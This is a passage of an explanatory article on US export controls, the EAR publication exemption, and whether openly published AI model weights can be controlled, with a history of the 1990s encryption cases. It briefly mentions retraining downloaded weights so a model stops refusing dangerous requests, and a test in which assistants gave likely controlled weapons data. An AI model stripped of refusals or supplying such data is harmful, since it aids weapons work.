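# The publication exemption in US export law and proposals to control open AI model weights

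## What US export controls cover and how they reach AI models

Export controls are laws that restrict sending goods, software or technical knowledge to other countries, usually to deny rivals military advantages. The United States applies them to computer chips, machine tools, encryption products and many other items. With a couple of exceptions, its main civilian export rules do not cover technology and software that anyone can freely obtain. They do not cover a conference paper or a program on a public website, and so far they have not covered AI models that anyone can download.

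As of December 2026, no US rule controls openly published model weights as such, and people disagree about whether that should change. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers combine), they are enough to run it. Some people fear that hostile governments or terrorists will use powerful models, and they see export controls as a way for a government to decide who gets the weights. Opponents see such controls as a system for licensing what people may publish. Members of Congress introduced a bill on the subject in 2024. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025, then announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. China circulated its own draft controls in October 2026.

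### The statute, the agency and the regulations

The legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the President signed on August 13, 2018 as part of that year's defense authorization act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described two of the statute's powers in a rule implementing it. ECRA directs the President to control exports of items, shipments of items between foreign countries, and transfers of items within a foreign country. It also directs the President to control what "U.S. persons" do in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services, regardless of the item involved. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that it had used this second power in January 2021 to restrict U.S. persons' support for certain foreign military-intelligence bodies.

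BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which implement the statute. People often describe the EAR as rules for "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods with military applications, but the regulations also cover purely commercial items and some munitions. Most weapons fall under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) instead.

In *Part 734*, the part of the EAR on scope, BIS states that the part sets out only how far the agency has exercised its legal authority and does not define that authority. This matters for AI because BIS may have chosen not to control something under the EAR even though ECRA would allow it to.

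### What an exporter asks, and in what order

BIS's *Part 732* walks exporters through the regulations in a long series of steps. Condensed, they come to this:

1. **Is the item subject to the EAR?** The exporter first sets aside anything that another agency controls exclusively, such as weapons under the ITAR, and then anything publicly available.
2. **Which entry on the Commerce Control List describes it?** Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives one of ten categories and the letter gives one of five groups. In 5D002, which covers encryption software, the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and the D for software. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry gets the catch-all label EAR99.
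3. **Where is it going?** Each entry lists reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. A table called the Country Chart shows which reasons trigger a license requirement for which country. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria have rules of their own.
4. **Who will receive it, and for what use?** Even an EAR99 item can need a license if the buyer is on a government blacklist or runs a weapons program.
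5. **Does a license exception apply?** If one does, the exporter can go ahead without applying. Otherwise it needs a license from BIS.

The order matters because the control list, the Country Chart and the checks on buyers apply only to items that are subject to the EAR. Many of those items still ship without a license. BIS notes that even with publicly available material, Americans must avoid supporting weapons proliferation and certain military-intelligence bodies.

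### Exports that never cross a border

Much of what BIS controls is knowledge. *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production, use, repair or similar handling of an item. This information can be tangible or intangible, such as a blueprint, a formula, a spoken explanation or something an engineer notices while looking at a machine. "Software" means one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. BIS separates source code, the form in which programmers write, from object code, the form a machine executes.

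An export, in the plainest sense, is a shipment or transmission out of the United States by any means, email included. A reexport takes place when someone ships or sends an item that the EAR cover from one foreign country to another. The EAR also have a special term, "release," for the moment when knowledge passes to someone. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or learns it through a spoken or written exchange. (In ordinary talk about AI, to "release" a model means to make it available to the public. The regulatory term is much narrower, and a conversation between two colleagues can satisfy it.)

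Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States is called a deemed export. BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected individuals, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons. If a laboratory in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, it has exported that technology to China, even though the technology never left the United States. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, so they deal with this rule routinely.

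Deemed exports cover technology and source code but not object code, so the legal classification of model weights has practical consequences. Weights don't fit neatly into the definition of either software or technology. They are not a program in the usual sense, because they do nothing until a program reads them, and they hardly explain how to do anything. When BIS created an entry for closed weights in January 2025, ECCN 4E091, it classified them as technology, as indicated by the E. A company could therefore need a license before letting some of its own staff handle the weights, a requirement that would not apply if BIS had classified them as object code.

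Under Part 734, storing unclassified technology or software on a foreign server is not an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards and the owner does not deliberately keep it in a country under a US arms embargo. But anyone who hands over the password knowing that this will release controlled technology needs the same authorization as for handing over the technology itself.

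### Items made abroad

US jurisdiction covers American items anywhere in the world and some foreign-made ones. For example, a foreign product that contains controlled American parts or software can be subject to the EAR if they make up more than a set share of its value, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for the most restricted destinations.

The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover a product that contains nothing American, based on how the product was made. The EAR now contain several of these rules, and most combine two tests. The first is whether the item is the immediate product of specified US technology or software, or came out of a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology. The second is where the item is going or who will get it. Under the rule for advanced computing chips, for example, advanced AI chips made outside the United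 States without any American materials are subject to the EAR, wherever they are headed, if key machines on the production line derive from listed US technology. Other versions apply only when a particular blacklisted company is a party to the deal.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 extended the idea to AI models by treating American-controlled computing hardware as the "plant" that produces weights trained abroad. But the EAR does not cover technology or software once it is publicly available, whether it is American or foreign-made.

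### Rules for everyone and letters to one company

BIS usually changes the controls by publishing a rule, which binds all exporters. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the agency would consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, subject to security requirements.

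BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which notifies it that a particular export now needs a license. The name comes from the regulations, which require a license once BIS has "informed" the exporter of the requirement. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2023), they can cover items that were not previously controlled, and BIS may send the letters ahead of a formal change in policy. The letters take effect immediately. If the goods are already in transit when notice arrives under one of the end-use or end-user provisions, BIS requires the exporter to stop until it has a license.

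The best-known examples involve AI chips. In 2022 BIS wrote to Nvidia and AMD about exports of certain chips, as the trade lawyer McPherson explained in *BIS "Individual" Notice Impose New Export Licensing Requirement on Certain NVIDIA Chips* (2022). BIS relied on § 744.21 of the EAR, which restricts exports for military use or to military users in China and several other countries. A public rule on chips followed that October. A year later BIS issued new chip rules that were due to take effect after 30 days, then told Nvidia that its licensing requirements applied immediately, Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a letter again, this time to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its models, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

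BIS letters take effect quickly, but the process can be less fair. A lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily complained that the newly restricted items do not appear on the control list and that BIS does not treat companies equally. A 2022 letter to the Commerce Secretary, posted on the House Foreign Affairs Committee's website, raised similar concerns, asking how BIS picks recipients and why some firms seemed to get carve-outs and grace periods that others did not. BIS letters are also limited to items subject to the EAR, because Section 744.21 restricts only those items. A letter under that section can add a license requirement to such an item but cannot by itself bring in something the EAR exclude.

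### Weights, prompts and training compute

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and usually sells access over the internet. The two are very different for export control, even though they can feel identical to a user, who types a question and gets an answer either way.

When a developer hosts a model, users receive only its answers to their prompts. The developer keeps the weights and can filter requests, keep logs, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads the weights has a complete copy and can run it privately, train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and pass it on. The developer cannot recall it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the same distinction and adds that an adversary could study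 the weights to build a competing system.

A developer that never exports its model's weights can still face export questions, because a model's answer can itself be controlled technology. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers with straightforward questions about several categories of weapons. Every model produced, in at least one category, information that would probably count as controlled technical data under the ITAR. The test was a proof of concept, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. Still, it supports the argument in Just Security that a company hosting a closed model may already be an exporter of what the model writes. That argument is harder to apply to open weights, since the developer may have no part in running the copy that produces the answer.

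Any rule about weights also has to specify which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly done this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, with thresholds such as 10^26. The standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Some models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters on any given token. For those, N is the number of active parameters and not the total.

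Training compute is a convenient measure for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is only a proxy for the capabilities regulators care about, since two models trained with the same compute can differ a lot in what they can do.

### The appeal of export control, and the obstacle

People who want to restrict weights keep returning to export control because it already has a statute, a licensing office and criminal penalties. A new licensing regime for AI would have to create these and settle years of argument over definitions. BIS can bring an export rule into force within weeks, and a letter within a day. Unlike most trade law, the EAR have never been limited to physical goods. They already treat a file transfer, or a conversation in an office, as something that may need a license, so a file of model weights looks like a natural addition to the control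 list.

That is roughly true of closed weights. For open weights, the first question is whether they are subject to the EAR. Under § 734.7, the publication exemption, the EAR does not cover technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, with two exceptions.

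## How the exemption for published information works

The exemption comes from two provisions of the EAR. Section 734.3(b)(3) lists kinds of information and software that the regulations do not cover, and § 734.7 defines the first item on that list, published information and software. The other items, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, include the results of fundamental research, teaching in university catalog courses, and the contents of patents and open patent applications. Someone who shares material on the list is outside the licensing system altogether, whereas an exporter who relies on a license exception has to meet its conditions.

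### The wording of § 734.7

The core of the exemption is in *§ 734.7 Published* of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. The EAR do not apply to unclassified technology or software that counts as "published," which means that someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination."

"Unclassified" means only that the government has not classified the information under the executive order on national security secrets, and such information can still be harmful. "Available to the public" concerns who can get the material, and "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" concerns whether they can pass it on. A report that anyone may read after promising not to share it meets the first of these two conditions but fails the second.

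Five examples of publishing follow. The words "such as" introduce them, so other ways can qualify too:

1. subscriptions that any individual can take out
2. libraries and other collections open to the public
3. unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend
4. unlimited distribution in any other form, including posting on a public website
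5. submission of work for publication

The fourth matters most for downloadable weights, but BIS's guidance on the others gives some idea of how much selectivity the agency will tolerate. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations: Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), issued alongside the current wording, says that a library with access controls to prevent theft is still open to the public. A conference can be invitation-only if all technically qualified people are eligible and the organizers choose among applicants by competence, but it is not open if they ban note-taking. A doctoral thesis counts as published if it is readily available in the university library, but a copy kept elsewhere in the institution may not count.

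Unlike the other examples, the fifth exempts material that is not yet public. An author may send a manuscript, a dataset, an algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to co-authors, editors and reviewers, to researchers doing fundamental research, or to the organizers of an open conference. The author must intend the work to become public if it is accepted. BIS says, for example, that a scientist needs no license to send a paper to a foreign journal, even if its subject normally requires a license for every country except Canada. Weights could perhaps count as a representation of knowledge, but the rest of the clause fits them badly because a company that posts weights on its own website has no editor to accept them.

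Paragraph (b) of § 734.7 keeps certain encryption software subject to the EAR even when it is published, and paragraph (c) does the same for computer files that are ready to run on a machine that makes guns. Neither paragraph covers model weights.

### The companion exemption for fundamental research

Researchers share a great deal before they publish, but apart from its rule on submissions, § 734.7 exempts work only once it is public. Section 734.8 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) covers earlier sharing. Technology or software that results from fundamental research is not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. It does not include work whose results the researchers have agreed to limit, whether to protect commercial secrets or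 national security.

Whether § 734.7 applies depends on what has happened to the material, while § 734.8 depends on where it came from and what the researchers plan to do with it. Under § 734.8, a professor can usually discuss unpublished results with a visiting Chinese scientist without a license, though BIS advises the professor to assume that someone will debrief the visitor about anything of military value. This exemption also applies to companies, because it depends on whether the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so.

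A developer that keeps its weights secret cannot use § 734.8 for them. Research results become subject to the EAR, if they are otherwise within its scope, once the developer decides to hold them as proprietary. A developer that plans to post its weights has a better claim. It also has a practical reason to make that claim, since its foreign engineers may work with the weights long before the public sees them. The claim is still open to challenge because the definition covers research whose results are "ordinarily" published, and the developers of the most capable models ordinarily keep their weights secret.

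Internal review can also affect the exemption. A sponsor may check research for patent issues, or for confidential information that it supplied, without affecting the exemption. But if the review is meant to let the sponsor withhold the results, BIS treats them as subject to the EAR. It does the same with results that researchers themselves hold back over security concerns. A company that tests a finished model for dangerous capabilities before deciding whether to post it therefore seems to have a weaker claim, at least until it decides, than one that committed to posting from the start. This gives companies an odd incentive to commit before testing, probably by accident, since BIS was writing about journal papers and corporate sponsors. A company that tests first can still regain the exemption once no restrictions on publication remain.

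### Where the exemption came from

Earlier export rules reached much the same result by formally licensing these exports under a standing license open to everyone. The Commerce Department's General License GTDA, for technical data available to all destinations, covered publicly available information, fundamental research and educational information. The digital-rights group EFF keeps a copy of a notice that referred members of CREN, an early academic computer network, to GTDA for what they could send abroad without a special license.

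The definition of fundamental research came from National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in 1985. The directive set a basic policy that the results of such research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. It did not provide a general test for when something counts as published.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave that test its current form in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a final rule that took effect on September 1, 2016. Before then, information counted as published when it became "generally accessible to the interested public in any form," according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software*. Printed and electronic publications also had to be free or priced at no more than the cost of reproduction and distribution. An official question-and-answer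 supplement, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, gave the example of a technical handbook that cost $500 to publish and sold for $15,000, and BIS considered it subject to the EAR.

The 2016 rule removed the price test from the definition and added the phrase about further dissemination. BIS said that the new definition closely followed the wording used by four groups through which the United States and other countries coordinate export controls, including the Wassenaar Arrangement. The change leaves some doubt about whether the exemption covers weights that a developer sells to anyone at a high price. The new text mentions people who want to "purchase" published information, which suggests that a price is acceptable. But BIS also said that the new definition had the same scope as the old one, and its guidance page *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* still gives free apps and free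 downloads as the common examples of public availability.

BIS gave mostly administrative reasons for the 2016 changes: clearer definitions, terms that matched those in the State Department's weapons rules, and less work for exporters. It said little about why public information should be exempt. The closest it came was an answer about patents in the 2016 FAQs, where it wrote that export controls could not restrict access to patented technology because anyone can get it from the public record and pass it on.

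This reasoning supports leaving already public information alone, but it is a weak reason to exempt the first publication, because a control might still work until then. Some commenters on the draft rule noticed this gap. One called internet posting a "loophole," since the website could be obscure and the posting brief, and another warned of "the risk of intentional abuse." BIS did not rebut either comment, and confirmed that anything published as § 734.7 describes is not subject to the EAR.

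The State Department has been stricter. *Publication is not a Panacea*, by the law firm Centre Law Group, explains that information is exempt from the ITAR only if someone makes it available in one of the ways the regulations list or with the department's explicit authorization. Software developers have come to rely on the more generous Commerce rule. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* describes that rule as an advantage of working in the open and notes that EU export rules have a similar exclusion. The foundation says that bringing published software under the EAR would be "a major shift in existing policy."

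### Technology, software or neither

Section 734.7 covers "technology" and "software," and weights fit neither definition neatly. They could count as technology because the definition extends to formulas and tables, and weights are a very large table of numbers. They could also count as software because they are part of a program. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the diffusion rule that the agency has since rescinded, called AI models "software programs" but listed their weights as technology.

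Whether weights count as technology or software matters a lot for deemed exports but little for the exemption, which treats the two alike once they are published. If weights were neither, their developer would probably be no worse off, because information outside the definition of "technology" is not subject to the EAR, as the 2016 rule made explicit in a note to § 734.3. Only classification as a commodity, meaning a physical good, would be a problem for the developer, because § 734.7 does not cover commodities. BIS has not classified weights that way. A hard drive, however, is a commodity even when the files on it are public.

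The exemption covers only what the developer has published. Posting a model's weights does not publish the methods used to train it, and a private version of a public model is still unpublished. BIS similarly says of encryption that a product using open source code is a new item, which the exporter has to assess as a whole.

It is harder to decide whether weights count as published when a developer posts its training code and data but keeps the weights. The old supplement stated that if a program's source code is public, so is the machine-readable code compiled from it. That rule offers only a weak analogy for treating weights as public because the code and data used to produce them are. Almost anyone can compile a program in minutes, while training a large model takes thousands of expensive chips and may not produce the same weights twice. The public can't get those weights in any practical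 sense until the developer posts them.

### Restrictive licenses and gated downloads

Developers usually attach a license to the weights they post. Some licenses let anyone use, modify and share the files, while others prohibit particular uses, such as weapons work, or exclude particular users, such as large competitors. Neither § 734.7 nor the guidance that BIS issued with it mentions terms like these, and practitioners have not said much about them either. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) that many open-weight models would escape the diffusion rule "depending on the terms of their license," but did not explain which terms would prevent this.

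The text suggests a distinction between limits on use and limits on sharing. An agreement not to design weapons with a model does not restrict dissemination, because the person who accepts it can still give copies to anyone in the world. Dissemination is restricted when someone agrees not to give copies to companies in certain countries.

Copyright complicates this in the developer's favor. BIS has said that copyright protections are not "restrictions" under § 734.7, so a journal article counts as published even though copyright generally stops readers from distributing copies. If a limit that strong is acceptable, it seems strange to penalize a developer whose license lets nearly everyone share the weights. The best reply is probably that a model license can also be a contract, and BIS did not mention contracts when it made the allowance for copyright. A promise not to pass on a file closely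 resembles a confidentiality agreement, which is the normal way to keep technology from becoming public.

A license that limits only use probably leaves a model's weights published, but one that limits who can receive copies might not. In the diffusion rule, BIS defined a closed-weight model as one whose weights were not published, with no intermediate category, so a freely downloadable model could have counted as closed if its license limited who could receive copies.

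Similar doubts arise when people have to register before downloading. A form that asks for a name and email address and then lets everyone through is like signing in at a library, and should not affect the exemption. The exemption is less clear if the developer reviews applications and rejects some. The developer could point to the invitation-only conference, where organizers may choose among qualified applicants. But organizers often have to choose because seats are limited, and downloads are not. BIS also expects every technically qualified person to be eligible. A developer that rejects qualified applicants because of their nationality or employer would have trouble meeting that condition, and banning recipients from sharing the file would further weaken its case.

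### Posting, early transfers and leaks

Putting weights on a public website sends them abroad as soon as a foreign user downloads them. The act of posting is exempt, along with everything that follows, because BIS's FAQs state that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question." This guidance matters because the exemption applies to material that someone "has" made available, which, read literally, might not include weights that were not public before the upload.

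The legal basis for that reading is less secure than it used to be. The same statement once appeared in the supplement, which was part of the Code of Federal Regulations even though BIS described it as illustrative. In 2016 BIS moved the questions and answers to its website. Thirty commenters had objected, some arguing that the answers would carry less weight there and could change without a formal rulemaking. BIS replied that nobody had identified a substantive provision that was missing from the regulations. But § 734.7 does not contain the sentence about "the transaction in question," which is substantive for anyone posting weights.

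If a developer privately sends weights to a foreign business partner on Monday and posts them on Friday, Monday's transfer does not make them public. The partner is not an editor, a reviewer or a conference organizer, so the rule on submissions does not cover the transfer unless the partner is doing fundamental research. Section 734.8 might cover it if the developer had already committed to publishing. Otherwise the weights were subject to the EAR on Monday, and nothing in § 734.7 suggests that Friday's posting excuses an earlier violation. Now that the diffusion rule is gone, no entry on the control list specifically covers weights, so such a transfer would normally need a license only because of the country or recipient involved, or because BIS had sent the company a letter requiring one.

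BIS explained in the 2016 rule that a hacker who steals controlled technology from a database is responsible for releasing it. The victim is not responsible unless it conspired with the hacker or knew in advance about the theft. The hacker needs the same authorization as any other exporter and can be liable without knowing that the technology was controlled.

Suppose the hacker then posts the weights for anyone to download. A commenter on the 2015 draft rule observed that the definition of "published" did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. In the final rule, BIS agreed and said that other laws deal with such cases. The definition therefore does not expressly require the owner's consent. On a literal reading, leaked weights become published and the EAR no longer apply to people who pass them on, although trade-secret law might. The owner could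 answer that it never lifted its own restrictions, so the weights are not available "without restrictions." The literal reading seems more likely to be right, given BIS's view that controls cannot restrict access to what is on the public record. But it would mean that a thief can end export control over a model by uploading it, and BIS might well resist that result if the model were important enough.

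### Four ways to give people access to a model

A hypothetical California company called Larkspur has just trained a large model and is considering four ways to give people access. For each, the question is whether the weights are subject to the EAR. If they are, BIS can require a license, but Larkspur does not necessarily need one.

Larkspur could post the weights on a public website under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and share the files as long as they keep the copyright notice. The weights would then almost certainly not be subject to the EAR. BIS took this view of open-weight models even in the diffusion rule, where it described not requiring a license for them as "consistent with its general practice." *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, also explains that published software and technology are outside the EAR. Larkspur would not have to find out who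 was downloading the model or where they lived.

If Larkspur instead used a license that barred companies based in China from using the weights and barred everyone else from giving them copies, it would be unclear whether the weights were subject to the EAR. The ban on sharing is a restriction on dissemination in the plain sense of the words, so a cautious lawyer would advise Larkspur to assume they were. Larkspur could argue, perhaps successfully, that anyone can download the file from a public website and that its license is more generous than ordinary copyright. Still, a company that added the ban to respect US security policy could end up more exposed to export control than one that shared its weights with everybody. Larkspur's position would be much stronger if the license only prohibited certain uses.

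Larkspur might prefer to give the weights to twenty selected researchers, some of them abroad. If the researchers have to keep them confidential, the weights are almost certainly subject to the EAR, because the public can't get them. The exemption for fundamental research in section 734.8 would not help, because it covers what comes out of the research, and a note to the section excludes controlled technology supplied as an input. The answer is less clear if Larkspur intends to publish the weights after the researchers test them. Section 734.7(a)(5) mentions researchers doing fundamental research, and BIS has said that a company may share proprietary information with a university group, including a Chinese member, if the university is free to publish it. Larkspur would have a reasonable case for exemption if its plan to publish were firm, but a weak one if it would publish only when it liked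 the test results.

Finally, Larkspur could keep the weights on its own servers and let the public use the model through a website. Even if millions of people used it, the weights would not be published and would almost certainly remain subject to the EAR. But a foreign customer who types in a question does not receive the weights. BIS treats access as a release of technology only if the technology is actually revealed, and the diffusion rule imposed no new restrictions on use through websites or programming interfaces.

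Just Security argued that the model's answers can still be controlled technology in their own right. An answer that repeats a public textbook contains information already published, but a new radar design that the model writes for one customer does not become public just because anyone could have asked for it.

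## Encryption source code in the 1990s

The encryption exception in § 734.7(b) is left over from a dispute in the 1990s. For several years, the US government required a license to post strong encryption code on the open internet. Three people sued, and the judges disagreed about how far the First Amendment protects code. The government dropped most of the requirement in 2000, before the courts settled the question. The dispute is probably the closest precedent for requiring developers to get a license to publish model weights, but code and weights differ in a way that mattered to some of the judges.

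### Why encryption counted as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most strong encryption as a weapon. Its munitions list, which covers tanks, body armor and radar, also included cryptographic software that could keep information secret. An ordinary computer running such software could do the job of a dedicated cipher machine.

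The government's main concern was intelligence gathering. The deputy director of the National Security Agency told a court that the spread of cryptographic products would make it easier for foreign targets to keep vital information from the United States. A State Department official added that terrorists and drug traffickers could use encryption too.

Anyone unsure whether a program was on the list could ask the State Department to decide by filing a "commodity jurisdiction request." Exporting a listed program required a license, and the department treated posting it online as an export. The weapons rules exempted information in the public domain, but the government said that this exemption covered only "technical data" and that cryptographic software was not technical data. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, became the target of a criminal investigation for publishing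 encryption software on the internet.

### Karn: a book and a disk

In February 1994, the network engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether export rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several strong ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a defense article. He appealed twice within the department and lost both times, the second in June 1995. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) mocked the distinction because foreigners could type in the code from the book.

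He sued, and in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government on every claim. Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belongs on the munitions list. In addressing the constitutional claims, he assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code and its explanatory comments. In a footnote, he declined to rule on source code without comments, which he described as merely a way of commanding a computer.

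Karn lost even on that assumption. Richey found the restriction "content-neutral" because the government was worried about what foreign users could do with the disk, not the ideas on it. Courts judge such restrictions by a fairly lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about burning draft cards. The government must have the power to regulate, must be pursuing an important interest, and must not restrict more speech than that interest requires.

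Karn argued that the control achieved nothing, since people abroad could already get the code from the internet or type it in from the book. Richey refused to weigh this argument because he considered it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which courts should not second-guess. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn had conceded that encrypting a message with the printed code took more time and effort.

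Richey's ruling has little force as precedent and does not bind other judges. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in an unpublished order, *Karn v. US Department of State* (1997), without deciding the constitutional questions, because the rules had changed in the meantime. The ruling still shows how the government could win even if code is speech.

### Commerce takes over, without the publication exemption

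In November 1996, President Clinton ordered that control of nonmilitary encryption exports move to the Commerce Department, a change that overtook Karn's appeal. Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the market for encryption products to the US economy.

Under the publication exemption, a simple transfer would have freed any published encryption code from export controls. Clinton (1996) prevented this in the executive order itself, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*. He stated that the government had to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity" and not any informational value, and he ordered officials not to treat it as "technology." He also determined that exports could do harm even where foreigners could get comparable products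 elsewhere, and that courts could not examine the evidence on this without exposing classified information.

The Bureau of Export Administration, now called BIS, set out the details in an interim rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996). The rule took effect on December 30, the day it was published, without prior public comment. Encryption software controlled under the rule remained subject to the EAR "even when publicly available," and the exemptions for fundamental research and university teaching did not apply to it either. Exporting it required a license for every country except Canada.

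For this software, the agency also defined "export" to include posting the code on a website that people outside the United States could reach. A publisher could post the code without exporting it by checking that every computer requesting the file was in the United States, warning each recipient about the controls and getting each one to acknowledge the warning. Printed source code remained exempt, but the agency reserved the option of controlling printed code that a reader could scan into a computer, which suggests it knew how weak the distinction between printed and electronic code was.

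The government also used the new system to encourage companies to build "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. For two years, companies that committed to making or selling such products could export other products using DES, a standard cipher with a 56-bit key, after an initial review. An ordinary license applicant had to persuade officials that the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. The agency had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could not ask a court to review the decision.

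### Bernstein: source code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, called Snuffle, as an academic paper, C source code, and English instructions for writing the program. The State Department told him that its earlier rules required a license for all three. In June 1995, after he had sued, it withdrew that claim for the paper.

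Snuffle was partly a protest. The government controlled encryption but not "hash functions," which condense data into a short fingerprint. Bernstein thought this was absurd, because anyone could turn a good hash function into a cipher, and Snuffle showed how. His code filled fewer than four printed pages. It did not include a hash function, so users had to add one before they could encrypt anything.

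The district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code was speech and then struck down the State Department's rules. After the 1996 transfer to the Commerce Department, she struck down that department's rules too, partly because they treated encryption software worse than other software. The government appealed, and two of three Ninth Circuit judges upheld her decision in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999).

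The majority treated the scheme as a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official gives permission. Courts presume such rules unconstitutional. Judge Betty Fletcher first asked whether Bernstein could bring a facial challenge, an attack on the scheme as a whole that does not require applying for a license. This depended on whether officials had broad discretion over speech and whether the scheme was closely enough connected to expression. Fletcher readily found that officials had broad discretion, since the scheme's vague reference to national security and foreign policy interests hardly limited them.

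The connection to expression was harder to establish. Fletcher concluded that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive. She reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it into object code. Bernstein's experts had testified that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and the government had offered no evidence against this. In a footnote, she declined to give an opinion on object code because Snuffle did not involve any.

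The government replied that it was regulating only what the code could do. Fletcher answered that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have. If it could, she wrote, the government might claim power over ordinary speech once computers could respond to spoken commands.

Fletcher then asked whether the scheme had enough safeguards to survive as a prior restraint. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case, a licensing scheme for speech needs a short, fixed time limit and prompt court review. The encryption rules had neither. *Freedman* also lists a third safeguard, that the censor must go to court to justify the restraint, but Fletcher did not need to decide whether it applied. The government might still have won by proving that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, but it did not try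 to prove this.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to discuss ideas, and that Bernstein might have a good claim about his own work. But he thought most people who export encryption code are supplying a tool. He wrote that most people "simply want to use the encryption source code" and that few can understand it. In his view the rules regulated conduct, so Bernstein could not challenge them as a whole.

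The victory lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, even in the Ninth Circuit, although other judges can still find its reasoning persuasive. The case was eventually dismissed. According to LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, the government said it did not intend to enforce the rules as written. Patel's 1997 decision remains. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)* calls it the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment, but a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

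### Junger: protected, but how strongly?

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted fell under the encryption controls. A printed chapter of his textbook did not need a license, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled code.

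District judge James Gwin ruled against Junger, holding that source code is so functional that the First Amendment does not protect it. A Sixth Circuit panel reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming.

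Martin, unlike Gwin, said the code's function mattered when a court weighed the government's reasons for regulating, not when it decided whether the code was protected. He described "intermediate scrutiny," which uses the *O'Brien* test that Richey had applied to Karn. Martin was stricter than Richey about evidence, and would require the government to show that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way." He accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but found that the record did not settle whether it did here.

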